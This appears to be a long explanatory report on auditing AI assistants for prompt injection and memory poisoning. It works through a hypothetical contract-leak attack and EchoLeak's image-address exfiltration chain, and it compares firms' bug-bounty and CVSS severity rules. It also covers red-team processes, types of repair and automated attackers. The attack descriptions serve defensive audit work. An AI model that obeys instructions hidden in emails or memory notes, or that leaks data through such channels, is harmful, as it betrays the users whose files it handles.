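Suppose that in March Anna asks the assistant to summarise an email that appears to come from a supplier. Hidden text in the email makes the assistant save a note that Anna wants every contract copied to an outside address. The summary is accurate. In April, she asks the assistant to send a contract to the warehouse. The application retrieves the note, and the assistant sends the contract to the attacker as well.

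This attack is both injection and poisoning. In March, the model follows an instruction in an email, which is an indirect prompt injection. In April, it relies on a memory that the injection corrupted, which is poisoning. Microsoft likewise classifies the "Summarize with AI" buttons as both prompt injection and memory poisoning, using the terms of ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

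Injection and poisoning can each happen alone. If the email had made the assistant forward the contract in March without saving anything, that would have been injection only. The false bank account in the shared folder is poisoning only, because the page contains no instructions for the model.

The mechanism of memory poisoning can fairly be described as delayed injection, since by April the note is just more text in the token sequence. Yang and colleagues present memory as something that makes indirect injection worse. But the company's defences face a different problem in April, because no hostile email arrives for a filter to catch and the application presents the note as Anna's own preference. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* points out that agents retrieve such entries without verifying where they came from.

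An auditor who finds this flaw has to record both the email and the note, because each needs its own fix. If the auditor reports only the email, the developers may stop the assistant from saving notes when a stranger tells it to. When the auditor sends the email again, no new note appears and the flaw looks fixed, but the assistant still follows the old note and sends contracts to the attacker. If the auditor reports only the note, the developers delete it, and the next email of the same kind creates another.

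The auditor also may not find the note by searching for the email's wording. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the software that writes memories may summarise or reword what it reads, and that the attack still works if the meaning survives. Yang and colleagues therefore have a model judge whether an entry preserves the attacker's text exactly, in different words or only in part. The auditor needs the entry as stored, the session that created it, and any later entries that repeat it. A test that ends with the March session would record an accurate summary and no harm.

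Deleting a compromised software package also removes only some of the damage. In the LiteLLM case, the attackers got in with stolen publishing passwords, left malicious files on users' machines and stole those users' passwords. LiteLLM therefore told affected users to replace every credential on the machine and look for signs of further compromise.

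## What counts as a vulnerability, and how its severity is scored

Once an auditor has recorded a flaw in the mail assistant, someone at the company has to decide what kind of problem it is. If a hostile email makes the assistant send a contract to a stranger, that is a security vulnerability, and the security team can respond by changing code or permissions. If an employee talks the assistant into explaining how to make a poison, that is a safety problem, which the company would probably take to the model's supplier. If the assistant gets a delivery date wrong with no attacker involved, that is an ordinary language model error, and the company may only warn users to check. The decision also affects whether an outside researcher gets paid for reporting the flaw and whether customers hear about it.

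Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguishes a security vulnerability, which is a loophole that requires a fix, from an abuse risk, which is often inherent in a useful feature. Prompt injection partly fits both categories, because it gives an attacker the kind of access that a vulnerability would but has no complete fix. Daniel Moore, a security engineer at Microsoft, says in a case study by the testing firm NetSPI that without structured criteria there is "no ability to establish scope, severity, or even quality of coverage". Several large firms have published criteria, which are based mostly on what the attacker gains.

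### What four firms accept and exclude

A bug bar is a table that a company's staff use to rate the severity of each type of flaw. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a machine-learning supplement to Microsoft's bug bar, and Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) announced a classification for AI products. Under the current version of that classification, a prompt injection is Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions as that user, with no user interaction. If the user has to click something, the rating drops to Important. Theft of a confidential model is also Critical, but Microsoft doesn't count getting an assistant to reveal its system prompt as a vulnerability.

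Microsoft doesn't give harmful content a severity rating. It decides only whether to investigate, based on factors such as how detailed the answer is and whether the information was already available. The tables also have no row for poisoned training data or memories, although Microsoft reserves the right to classify flaws it hasn't listed. An auditor who found the false note in Anna's assistant would probably have to rate it by its effect, as an injection that leaks contracts.

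Google moved its AI bug reports into a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025. The program excludes prompt injections that affect only what the model writes, but others can qualify. According to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, Google's examples of qualifying bugs include an indirect injection that unlocks a door and another that sends an attacker a summary of someone's email. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* is therefore only partly right to list prompt injections and jailbreaks as out of scope. In *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) ask people to report content problems through the product's feedback form, because it records details such as the model version.

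At launch, the highest base reward was $20,000, for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Gmail. SecurityWeek reports a maximum of $15,000 for attacks that steal sensitive data. Bonuses for good reports can raise the total for a single flaw to $30,000.

OpenAI puts the same kind of attack in a different category. Its Safety Bug Bounty, opened in March (OpenAI, 2026), accepts risks that may not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability, and the first on its list is third-party text that hijacks a user's agent. To qualify, the attack must cause a harmful action or leak sensitive information, and it must work at least 50% of the time. A separate security programme covers conventional flaws. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) lists base rewards of up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products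 and up to $100,000 for exceptional ones. Staff can move a report between the two programmes, so the label matters less to the researcher than it might seem.

Anthropic's main programme covers infrastructure and code. Its May 2026 policy excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and doesn't mention prompt injection by name. Anthropic also excludes dependency hijacking, so a researcher might earn nothing for finding a compromised package like LiteLLM in an Anthropic product.

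The gap in the wording has caused problems in handling reports. The researcher Johann Rehberger reported that hidden instructions could make Claude upload a user's private files to an attacker's account. Anthropic first closed the report as a model safety issue. TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* says the company now treats such vulnerabilities as reportable. This classification is sensible because the harm is data theft, whatever the model's part in it.

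OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks, in programmes that researchers must apply to join. Both want universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of questions, and focus on those related to biological weapons. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each one and requires a non-disclosure agreement. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled its reward to $50,000. 0DIN, a bounty programme that covers other companies' models, pays $500 to $1,000 for narrower jailbreaks that get past a model's safety rules.

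Severity criteria that focus on stolen data and unauthorised actions fit some attacks poorly. A job candidate who hides text in a CV to raise its score, for example, steals no data and performs no action as the recruiter. Microsoft's table lists manipulated output separately from the injections it rates Critical or Important. Google's 2023 criteria, reproduced in Dark Reading's *Establishing reward criteria for reporting bugs in AI products*, handled such attacks better because they accepted injections into tools whose answers people use to make decisions that directly affect the victims.

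### What OWASP and MITRE ATLAS add

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, keeps a list of ten major risks for applications built on language models and another for agents. The 2025 list for language models begins with prompt injection. It also includes data and model poisoning, supply-chain weaknesses, and excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires. The agent list adds risks such as hijacking an agent's goals and poisoning its memory.

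These lists help an auditor notice gaps in a test plan, and they give auditors and developers shared names for risks. But they rank broad categories, so a company can't use them to decide which of two findings to fix first. The prompt injection entry, for example, covers both the theft of a contract and a customer persuading a shop's chatbot to write poetry.

OWASP also includes system prompt leakage, which Microsoft doesn't consider a vulnerability and for which 0DIN pays $100. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because OWASP says developers shouldn't treat the system prompt as a secret and that the danger comes from passwords or access rules they put in it. Under its 2023 criteria, Google likewise accepted a leaked prompt only if it contained sensitive information.

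MITRE's ATLAS catalogue lists the techniques attackers use, from gathering information about a system to taking data out of it. Each technique has an identifier, and the catalogue includes case studies. An auditor can use it to describe an attack step by step, and the company can then check which steps its monitoring would catch. ATLAS doesn't score findings or give the chance that a technique will work against a particular product. A flaw in a named product is still usually identified by a CVE record with a CVSS score.

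### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's mail and files. Researchers at Aim Security found it. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers before the public disclosure in June 2025 and said the flaw had affected no customers.

The attack began with an email to an employee. It contained instructions for the model, worded as if they were meant for the employee, and Microsoft's injection filter let them through. Later, when the employee asked Copilot an ordinary question about work, Copilot's search retrieved the email along with internal material and put everything in the model's context.

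The model then followed the email's instructions, taking sensitive information from the context and putting it in the web address of an image in its answer. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites, but it missed one way of writing them. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically, which sent the stolen information out as part of the address. The browser would load images only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service could forward the request to the attacker's server. The employee never had to open the email or click a link.

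Microsoft issued one CVE number for the whole chain. It could arguably have issued more, since the CVE Program's rules generally give separate numbers to flaws that developers can fix independently. The link check and the service that passed on requests had ordinary web weaknesses, and developers could fix either without changing the model. But neither would have leaked this employee's data if the model had ignored the email.

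It makes sense to rate the severity of the chain by its final result. For Windows, Microsoft gives the higher rating to a flaw that combines with intended behaviour to do something worse. Anthropic's bounty rules similarly let a researcher combine vulnerabilities in one report when that is necessary to show the impact. The audit report should still list each broken step separately. Blocking the service that passed on requests would have stopped this attack, and a retest with the same email would have confirmed it, but the next attacker might find another way out.

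Microsoft and the National Vulnerability Database both scored EchoLeak with version 3.1 of CVSS:

| Field | What the scorer must decide | Microsoft | National Vulnerability Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Where the attacker can attack from | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low | Low |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None | None |
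| User interaction | Whether another person has to take part | None | None |
| Scope | Whether the harm reaches beyond the flawed component's own security authority | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | How much information leaks | High | High |
| Integrity | How much the attacker can alter | Low | None |
| Availability | How much service the attacker can disrupt | None | None |
| **Base score** | | **9.3 (Critical)** | **7.5 (High)** |

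The scorers disagreed on two fields, scope and integrity. A changed scope makes sense if Copilot is a separate system from the mail and files it reads, but not if they are all one service. On integrity, the attacker influenced Copilot's answer but didn't need to alter stored data. Changing only the scope raises the lower score to 8.6, changing only the integrity rating raises it to 8.2, and changing both raises it to 9.3.

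The fields they agreed on are debatable too. CVSS 3.1 counts any necessary participation by someone other than the attacker as user interaction, and the employee had to ask Copilot a question that brought up the email. With that field set to "required", Microsoft's score would be 8.2, below the threshold for Critical. Microsoft's "none" doesn't strictly fit the definition, but it is easy to defend because Copilot is meant to be asked questions. CVSS 4.0 has a middle value, "passive", for a user who is just working normally, which seems to describe EchoLeak best.

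Low complexity means an attacker can expect repeatable success. EchoLeak worked only if the search retrieved the email and the model followed its instructions. An attacker could make both more likely but could not guarantee either. If Microsoft had rated complexity "high" and changed nothing else, its score would also have been 7.5.

### Where CVSS fits badly

CVSS has no field for how often an attack works, and the complexity field in version 3.1 has only two values. Suppose an injection succeeds on 8% of attempts. An attacker who sends it to 1,000 employees could expect about 80 successes, so the flaw is serious despite the low rate. It is much less serious if the attacker needs to hijack one particular person's assistant and every failure triggers an alert.

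Bounty rules can be even cruder. OpenAI's 50% requirement would exclude this attack however many people received it. tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026) argues that such a requirement, applied naively to AI products, shuts out most real findings. The blog gives no count to support "most", but the objection is sound. Firms do need some rule, because their staff have to see an attack work before they can confirm it, and they receive many bad reports. Markovic's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026) describes how invalid AI-generated reports led Google to stop accepting product vulnerabilities in that programme. Instead of setting a fixed threshold, a firm could ask for the number of attempts and successes, then consider the success rate together with the harm and the number of likely targets.

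Impact also depends on which tools the customer has connected to the agent. Similarly, in ordinary software, a flaw in a web server does more damage if the server runs with administrator rights, and CVSS lets customers adjust a score for their own environment. With an agent, however, an employee can make an old finding much worse by connecting a new tool, without anyone changing the vulnerable product or reviewing the finding's score.

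The third difficulty is that many products may use the same model. Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library, received one CVE number in 2021 and a score of 10.0. Every company that used the library could check its version and install the repaired one. If an injection works against a popular model, by contrast, there may be no repaired version to install, and each product's prompts, filters and tools change the result. A single score for the model would be wrong for most of the products, but separate scores could hide that the products' flaws share a cause.

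A CVE record also has to be public to help customers. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that the three firms paid researchers for finding flaws in their agents and then kept quiet about the flaws. A firm that has already repaired a service on its own servers may see little need for a public notice, but customers may still want to search their records for earlier thefts. OpenAI has a policy for assigning CVE numbers and publishing confirmed ones. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says the company will automatically publish reports that earn $10,000 or more in its Google and Alphabet programme if researchers submit them after 1 December 2026, but it doesn't mention the AI programme.

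### Proposed additions to CVSS

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is meant to score what CVSS leaves out. Starlog's summary of a code repository for the system lists factors such as the model's resistance to attack, the sensitivity of its data, and the importance of the decisions people base on its output. That last factor would help with the CV case, because a manipulated hiring score matters more than a manipulated film recommendation.

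Several of these factors describe the whole product, however, so they would be the same for every flaw in it. They help a company decide which product to audit first, but they don't help it choose between two findings in the mail assistant. Another factor covers ethical implications, including bias and accountability, which two careful auditors could easily score differently. Microsoft and the National Vulnerability Database already scored EchoLeak 1.8 points apart using eight fairly well-defined fields. Adding fields that call for judgement would probably widen such gaps while making the scores look more precise. tianpan.co suggests the simpler remedy of describing each severity level in plain language and tying payments to those descriptions.

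Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Anthropic proposed a severity framework for jailbreaks, modelled on CVSS, in June 2026 and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A shared scale could separate a universal jailbreak that reveals weapons information from a trick that makes a chatbot swear. It would have to measure something different from CVSS, because a jailbreak's severity depends largely on how much the answer adds to what a person could already find. Assessing that may take a biologist rather than a security engineer.

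### Attacks that need the user's approval

Firms and researchers often disagree about attacks that work only after the user has agreed to something. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks whether the user trusts a folder before working in it, and asks permission before running certain commands. An attacker might publish a software project whose settings or documents lead the agent to do harm once the user agrees.

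According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code has only the permissions that the user grants, and the user is responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands before approving them. The bounty policy applies this to a mode in which the agent edits files without asking each time. If another program on the computer then runs those files, Anthropic doesn't consider that a vulnerability in Claude Code. A good argument for this position is that a programming agent has to run code to be useful, and if every harmful command that a user approved counted as a flaw in the agent, the only fix would be to remove the feature.

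Researchers reply that approval means little if users can't tell what they are approving. Someone who trusts a folder may think they are allowing the agent to read it, without realising that settings in the folder can start a program. People also tend to stop reading approval requests when there are many of them. Anthropic acknowledges this "prompt fatigue" in its documentation and lets users approve common safe commands in advance. In 2025, the security firm Checkmarx showed that an attacker could fill Claude Code's approval request with harmless text, pushing the dangerous part out of view. Anthropic did not accept this as a vulnerability.

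The two sides do agree that it is a vulnerability when the agent acts without the approval it is supposed to get. CVE-2025-59536 was a bug that let Claude Code run code from a project before the user accepted the trust request. According to Anthropic's bounty policy, the company is working on a general fix for attacks that bypass the permission request for commands. It still welcomes reports of these attacks but will probably close many as duplicates.

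Existing severity scales offer a compromise for the cases in between. Microsoft's *SDL Security Bug Bar (Sample)*, written for ordinary software, allows a Critical server flaw to drop to Important if the attack needs user interaction. The AI bug bar similarly lowers the rating of injections that need a click. An auditor could likewise count a misleading approval request as a real flaw with a lower rating, and exclude only attacks in which the request clearly showed the user what the agent was about to do.

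## How Microsoft, Google and other large firms run an audit

Microsoft and Google have each described how they audit AI products in enough detail to follow the process from the first plan to the retest. Much of it resembles a security test of ordinary software such as webmail. The main difference comes at the end, when developers repair the flaws. They can fix an AI product in several ways, and some of those fixes may stop working when the model is replaced.

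### Microsoft's AI Red Team

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018, building on its existing red teams. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the early work covered conventional security flaws and evasion attacks, in which someone alters an input so that a model misclassifies it, as when a spammer rewords an email to get past a filter. The work broadened when Microsoft began connecting language models to other software, starting with Bing Chat in February 2023. Microsoft says dozens of specialists spent hundreds of hours before that release looking for security flaws and harmful answers, in addition to the usual security checks.

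Between 2021 and October 2024, the team carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* reports more than 100 operations in 2025, 1.5 times as many as the year before. That implies roughly 70 in 2024, so either most of the earlier 80 took place that year or the company now counts operations differently.

Even so, the red team examines only a small part of what Microsoft releases. Between July 2025 and June 2026, staff submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for review before release, or about 25 for every red team operation. This ratio is rough because the periods differ by six months and one operation can cover several products. The team concentrates on novel and high-impact products. For the rest, employees answer a few factual questions, software assigns the requirements that apply, and the product's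 own developers do much of the testing. A customer therefore can't assume that the red team has attacked a particular Copilot feature.

### Working backwards from the harm

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise red teams to decide what to look for by starting with the harm an attack could do, then working backwards to how an attacker could cause it. They find it helpful to ask what the system can do and where people use it. The same model poses more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write fiction. A model's limits can also rule out tests. For example, some attacks hide an instruction in base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and a small model that can't decode base64 won't follow the instruction.

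For the mail assistant, the list of possible harms might begin with the assistant sending a contract to a stranger and sending a colleague a fraudulent message from Anna's address. A team that started with well-known jailbreaks could spend days getting the assistant to swear, which would matter much less to the company.

Microsoft's team describes each attack with a scheme of five parts. Applied to the mail assistant, it might look like this:

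| Part | What it records | The mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System | The whole product under test | The assistant's model, tools and memory, and the webmail around them |
| Actor | The person the testers imitate | A stranger who can send Anna an email |
| Techniques | The steps of the attack, with MITRE's identifiers where they fit | Hide an instruction in an email that seems to come from a supplier, then wait for Anna to ask for a summary |
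| Weakness | What makes the attack possible | The model follows instructions in emails, and the application sends attachments to any address without asking Anna |
| Impact | The harm that results | The attacker receives a contract |

Most of this would fit in a conventional threat model. The main addition is an actor who may mean no harm. For example, Anna might ask the assistant to send the warehouse the delivery terms, and it might attach the whole contract, including confidential prices. A conventional red team would probably leave that mistake to quality control, even though it leaks the prices.

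The scheme also allows for several weaknesses in one attack and several mitigations for one weakness. This is useful for the contract leak because, if the auditors recorded only the model's behaviour, the developers might spend months trying to change it and never add the missing approval step.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say the attacks that work best often combine weaknesses in different parts of a product. In one operation, the testers used prompts in a language that is rare in training data to find out which internal functions a product had. They then planted instructions in material the model would read, which led it to write a script that called those functions and extracted private user data. The testers wrote all the prompts by hand, although the team also has an automation tool, PyRIT, which the next section describes. The operation resembles the webmail penetration test, where each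 weakness led to the next.

### An old web flaw in an AI video product

In one of Microsoft's published cases, testers examined a generative AI application that processed videos its users uploaded. They didn't attack a model. They scanned the services behind the application and found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a free program that many other programs use to convert video. The old version made the product vulnerable to server-side request forgery, listed as weakness type CWE-918.

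This flaw lets an outsider choose where a server sends its requests. The server is inside the company's network, so it can reach machines that the outsider can't, and those machines may trust its requests because of where they come from. This is another case of the confused deputy. The testers submitted a malicious playlist, a small file that tells video software where to find the pieces of a video, and checked the product's responses for details of internal resources. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, an attacker could have used the flaw to gain privileges within the system.

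The developers updated FFmpeg, which removed the known flaw, and moved it into an isolated environment with no network access. The isolation also protects against request forgery flaws in FFmpeg that nobody has found yet.

A tester who only typed prompts into this product would have missed the problem, while a conventional scanner that checks version numbers might have found it quickly. Microsoft chose this single case as an illustration, and Bullwinkel and colleagues don't say how many of their operations found ordinary flaws. They also cite outside research showing that an eavesdropper could work out much of what GPT-4 and Microsoft's Copilot had written to a user, despite the encryption, from the lengths of the tokens sent over the network. Only a change in how the products transmitted data could prevent this. These examples show that an AI audit can't replace a conventional one, because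 changing the model would not have fixed either product.

### From the red team's report to a release

Microsoft's red team finds flaws, and the product teams, who know the code, are responsible for fixing them. As a result, what the testers learned can easily stay in a report about one product, even though a similar attack would often work on another. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) acknowledges this problem and offers RAMPART, a free testing framework, as part of the answer. The red team built it, and Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents* reports that the company used it internally before releasing it.

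With RAMPART, engineers turn a finding into a test that runs every time someone changes the product. For the contract leak, the test would put the hostile email in an inbox, ask for a summary and check whether the sending tool ran. If it did, the change would not go ahead until someone dealt with the failure. Results can vary between runs, so engineers can repeat the test and set a minimum pass rate. Microsoft's example requires an action to be safe in at least 80% of runs. That would be far too low for the contract leak, because the product could leak the contract in one run out of five and still pass.

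Copilot Cowork, which became generally available in June 2026, shows how the process works for a product much like the mail assistant. It is an agent that sends emails and manages calendars in a customer's Microsoft 365 account. Because it acts for the user, it had to go through Microsoft's review for sensitive uses. The reviewers and the red team identified jailbreaks, indirect injection, harmful content and inaccuracy as main risks. The developers wrote tests for those risks and added safeguards. Cowork warns the user about suspected injections and can't reach anything that the user can't. It also asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user's original request gave permission.

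An auditor should look closely at that exception. When Anna asks her assistant to tell the warehouse about a delivery, she permits it to send a message. Microsoft doesn't say in its case study whether that permission would also cover a second recipient added by a hostile email. Limiting the agent to Anna's own access doesn't help much, since her access is what the attacker wants. Microsoft reports that the tests showed "a higher degree of resistance", but gives no figures and doesn't say what the comparison was.

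Outsiders still find flaws after release. Microsoft's Security Response Center received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, of which more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. It classified 28% of cases as not a vulnerability and could not reproduce another 4.5%.

Outside researchers showed that an attacker could use Copilot to open files without leaving an entry in the audit log that customers rely on. Microsoft fixed the logging and also checked whether anyone had exploited the gap. It had more detailed records in a separate system, and a search of over 90 million security logs found no evidence of exploitation. Without those records, Microsoft could still have fixed the flaw, but it could have told customers much less about whether anyone had exploited it.

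### Google Workspace's loop

In Google's Workspace office suite, which includes Gmail and Docs, the Gemini assistant reads users' mail and files. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a repeating process that draws on four sources of attacks. Human red teams imitate attackers, using realistic user profiles. Software automatically generates and revises attacks. Outside researchers send reports through the bounty programme, and Google invites some of them to attack features before release. Staff also look for published attacks on social media, in blogs and in the press, and try to reproduce them.

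When a researcher reports, for example, that a hidden instruction in an email makes Gemini add a malicious link to its summary, Google's staff first reproduce the attack and check whether they already know about it. They then record its technique and impact in a central catalogue and assign it to the people responsible for fixing it. Reports from every source go into the same catalogue, so the people who test Docs can also use an attack found in Gmail.

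Next, a Google system called Simula generates variants of the attack. For this email, the variants might use different wording or put the instruction in an attachment. Google uses some variants to train its defences and keeps others for testing, so that a defence can't pass simply because it was trained on the test examples.

The developers then update several defences, some of which take longer than others. They can quickly change the rules on which links Gemini may show, which actions need the user's confirmation and which tools it may use in sequence, because these rules are settings in a central system. For an urgent threat, staff can block any text that matches a certain pattern, which Gavish calls a "point fix". It takes longer to retrain the classifiers, the smaller models that scan emails and files for malicious instructions. The developers also revise the written instructions for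 defences that are themselves language models. Google also trains Gemini to ignore commands it finds in a user's data.

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) shows how these layers protect a user. If the classifiers find malicious instructions in one of several emails, Gemini can leave that email out and answer from the rest. The application also surrounds the content with reminders for the model to keep to the user's task. It replaces suspicious links with a notice, and Gemini asks for confirmation before an action such as deleting a calendar event. A rule also stops Gemini from displaying images from outside addresses, which Google says would have blocked EchoLeak's method of sending data out through an image.

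Finally, Google simulates attacks on Gmail, Docs and other Workspace products, using a standard set of test material. It runs the simulation with and without the new defence and holds everything else constant, so the difference in results should come from the defence. Comparing this month's results with last month's would be less reliable, because the model and the product's features might have changed in between.

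However, the variants are all based on known attacks. A classifier could recognise nearly every variation on the researcher's email and still miss an attack that uses a different idea. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy training left such a gap, since people still broke a model that scored perfectly on a fixed set of attacks. Google's process continually adds new attacks, which is its best protection against this problem.

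Gavish says that training has reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemini without making it less efficient at routine work, but he gives no rates. He also doesn't say how often the filters remove harmless emails. The only improvement he quantifies is a 75% increase in synthetic data generation, which shows that Google can produce more test material but not that its users are safer.

### What the firms disclose

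Microsoft explains who does what in an audit and describes individual cases, while Google explains the sequence of steps but doesn't follow a real flaw through them. Neither account gives the success rate of an attack on a product before and after a repair, which customers would most want to know.

OpenAI has published figures of this kind for a model in its work on the instruction hierarchy. They are more informative than a claim that the model is more resistant, but they don't show how OpenAI decides what to test in an agent that reads email, who fixes the flaws, or which results would delay a release.

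Anthropic's bounty policy and its Claude Code documentation explain how the company handles researchers' reports, but they don't describe its own audits. Amazon is helping Anthropic draft a severity scale for jailbreaks, but the scale doesn't show how Amazon tests its own products or provide a basis for a comparison with Meta.

These differences in disclosure don't show which firm does the best testing, since a firm can test thoroughly and publish little. Firms also have a good reason to withhold details, because criminals could use a list of attacks that still work. But Microsoft and Google could publish overall attack success rates before and after a repair without revealing the attacks themselves. Outside testers might also provide a check. Microsoft says it worked with ten outside firms on general AI risks and red teaming over the past year, and it is building an alliance with university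 researchers.

### What "fixed" means

The webmail's search box had one complete fix, which an auditor could confirm with a single retest. The contract leak is harder to close. The developers could respond to it in at least five ways:

| Repair | What the developers do | What they gain | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code patch | Correct a bug that let attachments skip the approval screen | The application asks Anna about every attachment, whatever the model produces | Another route to the sending tool has a similar bug, or Anna approves without looking |
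| Blocked pattern | Remove any email that contains the attacker's phrase | That phrase no longer reaches the model | The attacker rewords the email |
| Retrained classifier | Train a filter on the email and its variants | The filter catches more emails of this kind | It misses some hostile emails and blocks some harmless ones |
| Retrained model | Ask the supplier to train the model to ignore such instructions | The model follows them less often | New wording works, or the training changes other behaviour |
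| Removed permission | Stop the assistant from sending files outside the company | No email can make it send one | The attacker uses another way out, or someone restores the permission |

Microsoft divides defences into two kinds. A deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack will fail, even though the model's output varies. A probabilistic defence, such as a classifier or model training, makes the attack less likely to succeed. Code patches, blocked patterns and removed permissions are all deterministic, but they are not equally strong. A blocked pattern stops only text that matches it, so it may give little protection against an attacker who can rephrase.

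Even a carefully designed block can miss some forms of an attack. The researcher Johann Rehberger reported that an injection could leak data from a Microsoft product through an image's address. Microsoft blocked that route, then looked for related ones, such as certain untrusted links, and blocked those too. The EchoLeak attack also used an image address, written in a form that Copilot's link check missed.

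Blocking the route also leaves the model vulnerable to injection. Microsoft does this deliberately, since it assumes that some injections will get past its other defences and tries to make sure they do no harm. This approach is sensible, but it fixes only the leak, so an audit report on the mail assistant should track the two weaknesses separately. If the developers add the approval step, the report can mark the leak as fixed but leave the second weakness open, because the model still follows instructions in emails.

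Removing the permission is the strongest protection against this leak, but also the most inconvenient, because Anna would have to send contracts to suppliers herself. A company might reasonably block the attacker's phrase on the first day, retrain the filter over the following weeks, and limit the permission if neither is good enough. However, someone might close the finding after the first day, before the other fixes are considered.

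To retest a code patch, the auditor can repeat the original attack and read the changed code, but to retest a classifier or a model, the auditor needs to send the original email many times and then try variants. Microsoft likewise says that a team responding to an incident must reproduce it and check that the fix holds against variants of the attack. The auditor should judge the result by which tools ran, because Anna can get an accurate summary while the contract is sent in the background. The retest also needs some ordinary requests, because an assistant that refuses to send anything would be useless but still pass every attack test.

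Microsoft remarked that some earlier injections no longer worked on Copilot. When nobody can say why an attack stopped working, its failure is the weakest evidence of a repair. The mitigations Microsoft had deployed may well be the reason, but a new model or chance could produce the same result, and neither would protect users for long.

Microsoft recommends break-fix cycles, in which testers attack the product, measure the risk, wait for the developers' changes and attack it again. The company used this method to train its Phi-3 language models. A conventional audit often has one main round of testing and a retest, which is enough when each fix changes a few lines of code. This is less suitable for a model, because training that corrects one behaviour can affect others and introduce new problems.

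### When the supplier updates the model

Suppose the company closes the contract finding in June, and its supplier replaces the model in July. The company hasn't changed any of its own code. The approval step and any removed permission still work, because they apply to whatever the model produces. But the developers wrote the system prompt by trial and error on the old model, and the new one may respond to it differently. The old model had also been trained to resist hostile emails. The supplier may have repeated that training on the new model, but the company can't assume that it had the same effect.

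A more capable model may be safer or less safe. In the tests of OpenClaw, the strongest model resisted far more attacks than the weakest. But Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the larger Phi-3 models generally followed instructions better, and they warn that this may also make models easier to jailbreak. New abilities can also make it worth running tests that the auditors had ruled out. For example, if the June model couldn't read base64 but the July model can, attacks encoded in base64 are now worth trying.

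Updates also cause problems in ordinary software, so a careful team reruns its tests after installing a new version of FFmpeg. But FFmpeg's source code is public, so a reviewer can find the changed lines and concentrate on them. Comparing an AI model's old and new weights would show billions of different numbers, but not which instructions in emails the new model will follow. This is a good reason to test the model again after an update, though it doesn't establish how often a fixed injection vulnerability returns.

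Developers' own changes matter as well as the supplier's updates, such as when they rewrite the system prompt in response to users' complaints or connect a new tool. In Microsoft's experience, AI systems change faster than traditional software, which is one reason it recommends several rounds of red teaming and automated measurement over time.

The company can rerun its saved tests after every change instead of repeating the whole audit. This takes little work once engineers have written the tests. The tests only check whether old attacks work again, so someone also has to consider what the new model or tool makes possible and look for attacks that use it. If the supplier lets customers stay on a fixed version for a while, the company can do this before it switches. Either way, the audit report should name the model version used in each retest, so that nobody treats a pass on one version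 as evidence about a later one.

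## Automated attackers and the tools that run them

Tests saved from an audit can show whether an old attack works again after an update. Finding a new attack requires writing an untried email, seeing what the assistant does with it, and repeatedly changing the wording. Large firms now automate much of this work with programs that resemble the fuzzers auditors use on webmail. A fuzzer can detect a failure by watching for a crash, but that method misses attacks such as one that makes a mail assistant send a contract to a stranger, because the software keeps running normally.

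### Why firms automate the search

According to Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), searching for injection flaws by hand is slow and inefficient, especially because models change so quickly. Model output also varies randomly, so testers have to try each attack more than once. If the testers of the mail assistant send each of 50 hostile emails 20 times, they run 1,000 trials, and they have to start again whenever the supplier replaces the model or a developer rewrites the system prompt.

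Hand-written attacks also cover only a small part of what an attacker might try. People write in the languages they know and tend to write variations on attacks they have already seen. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports that the company's automated attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in reports from outsiders.

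Software can also use the result of one attack to improve the next, and can repeat this many more times than a person would. This matters because a weak attack reveals little about a product's security. For example, an assistant that ignores 50 emails with clumsy injected instructions may still obey a better-written one.

An automated attacker keeps the emails that bring the assistant closer to a harmful action. Many modern fuzzers similarly keep an input, and alter it further, when it makes the program run code that earlier inputs didn't reach.

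### How Google DeepMind attacks Gemini

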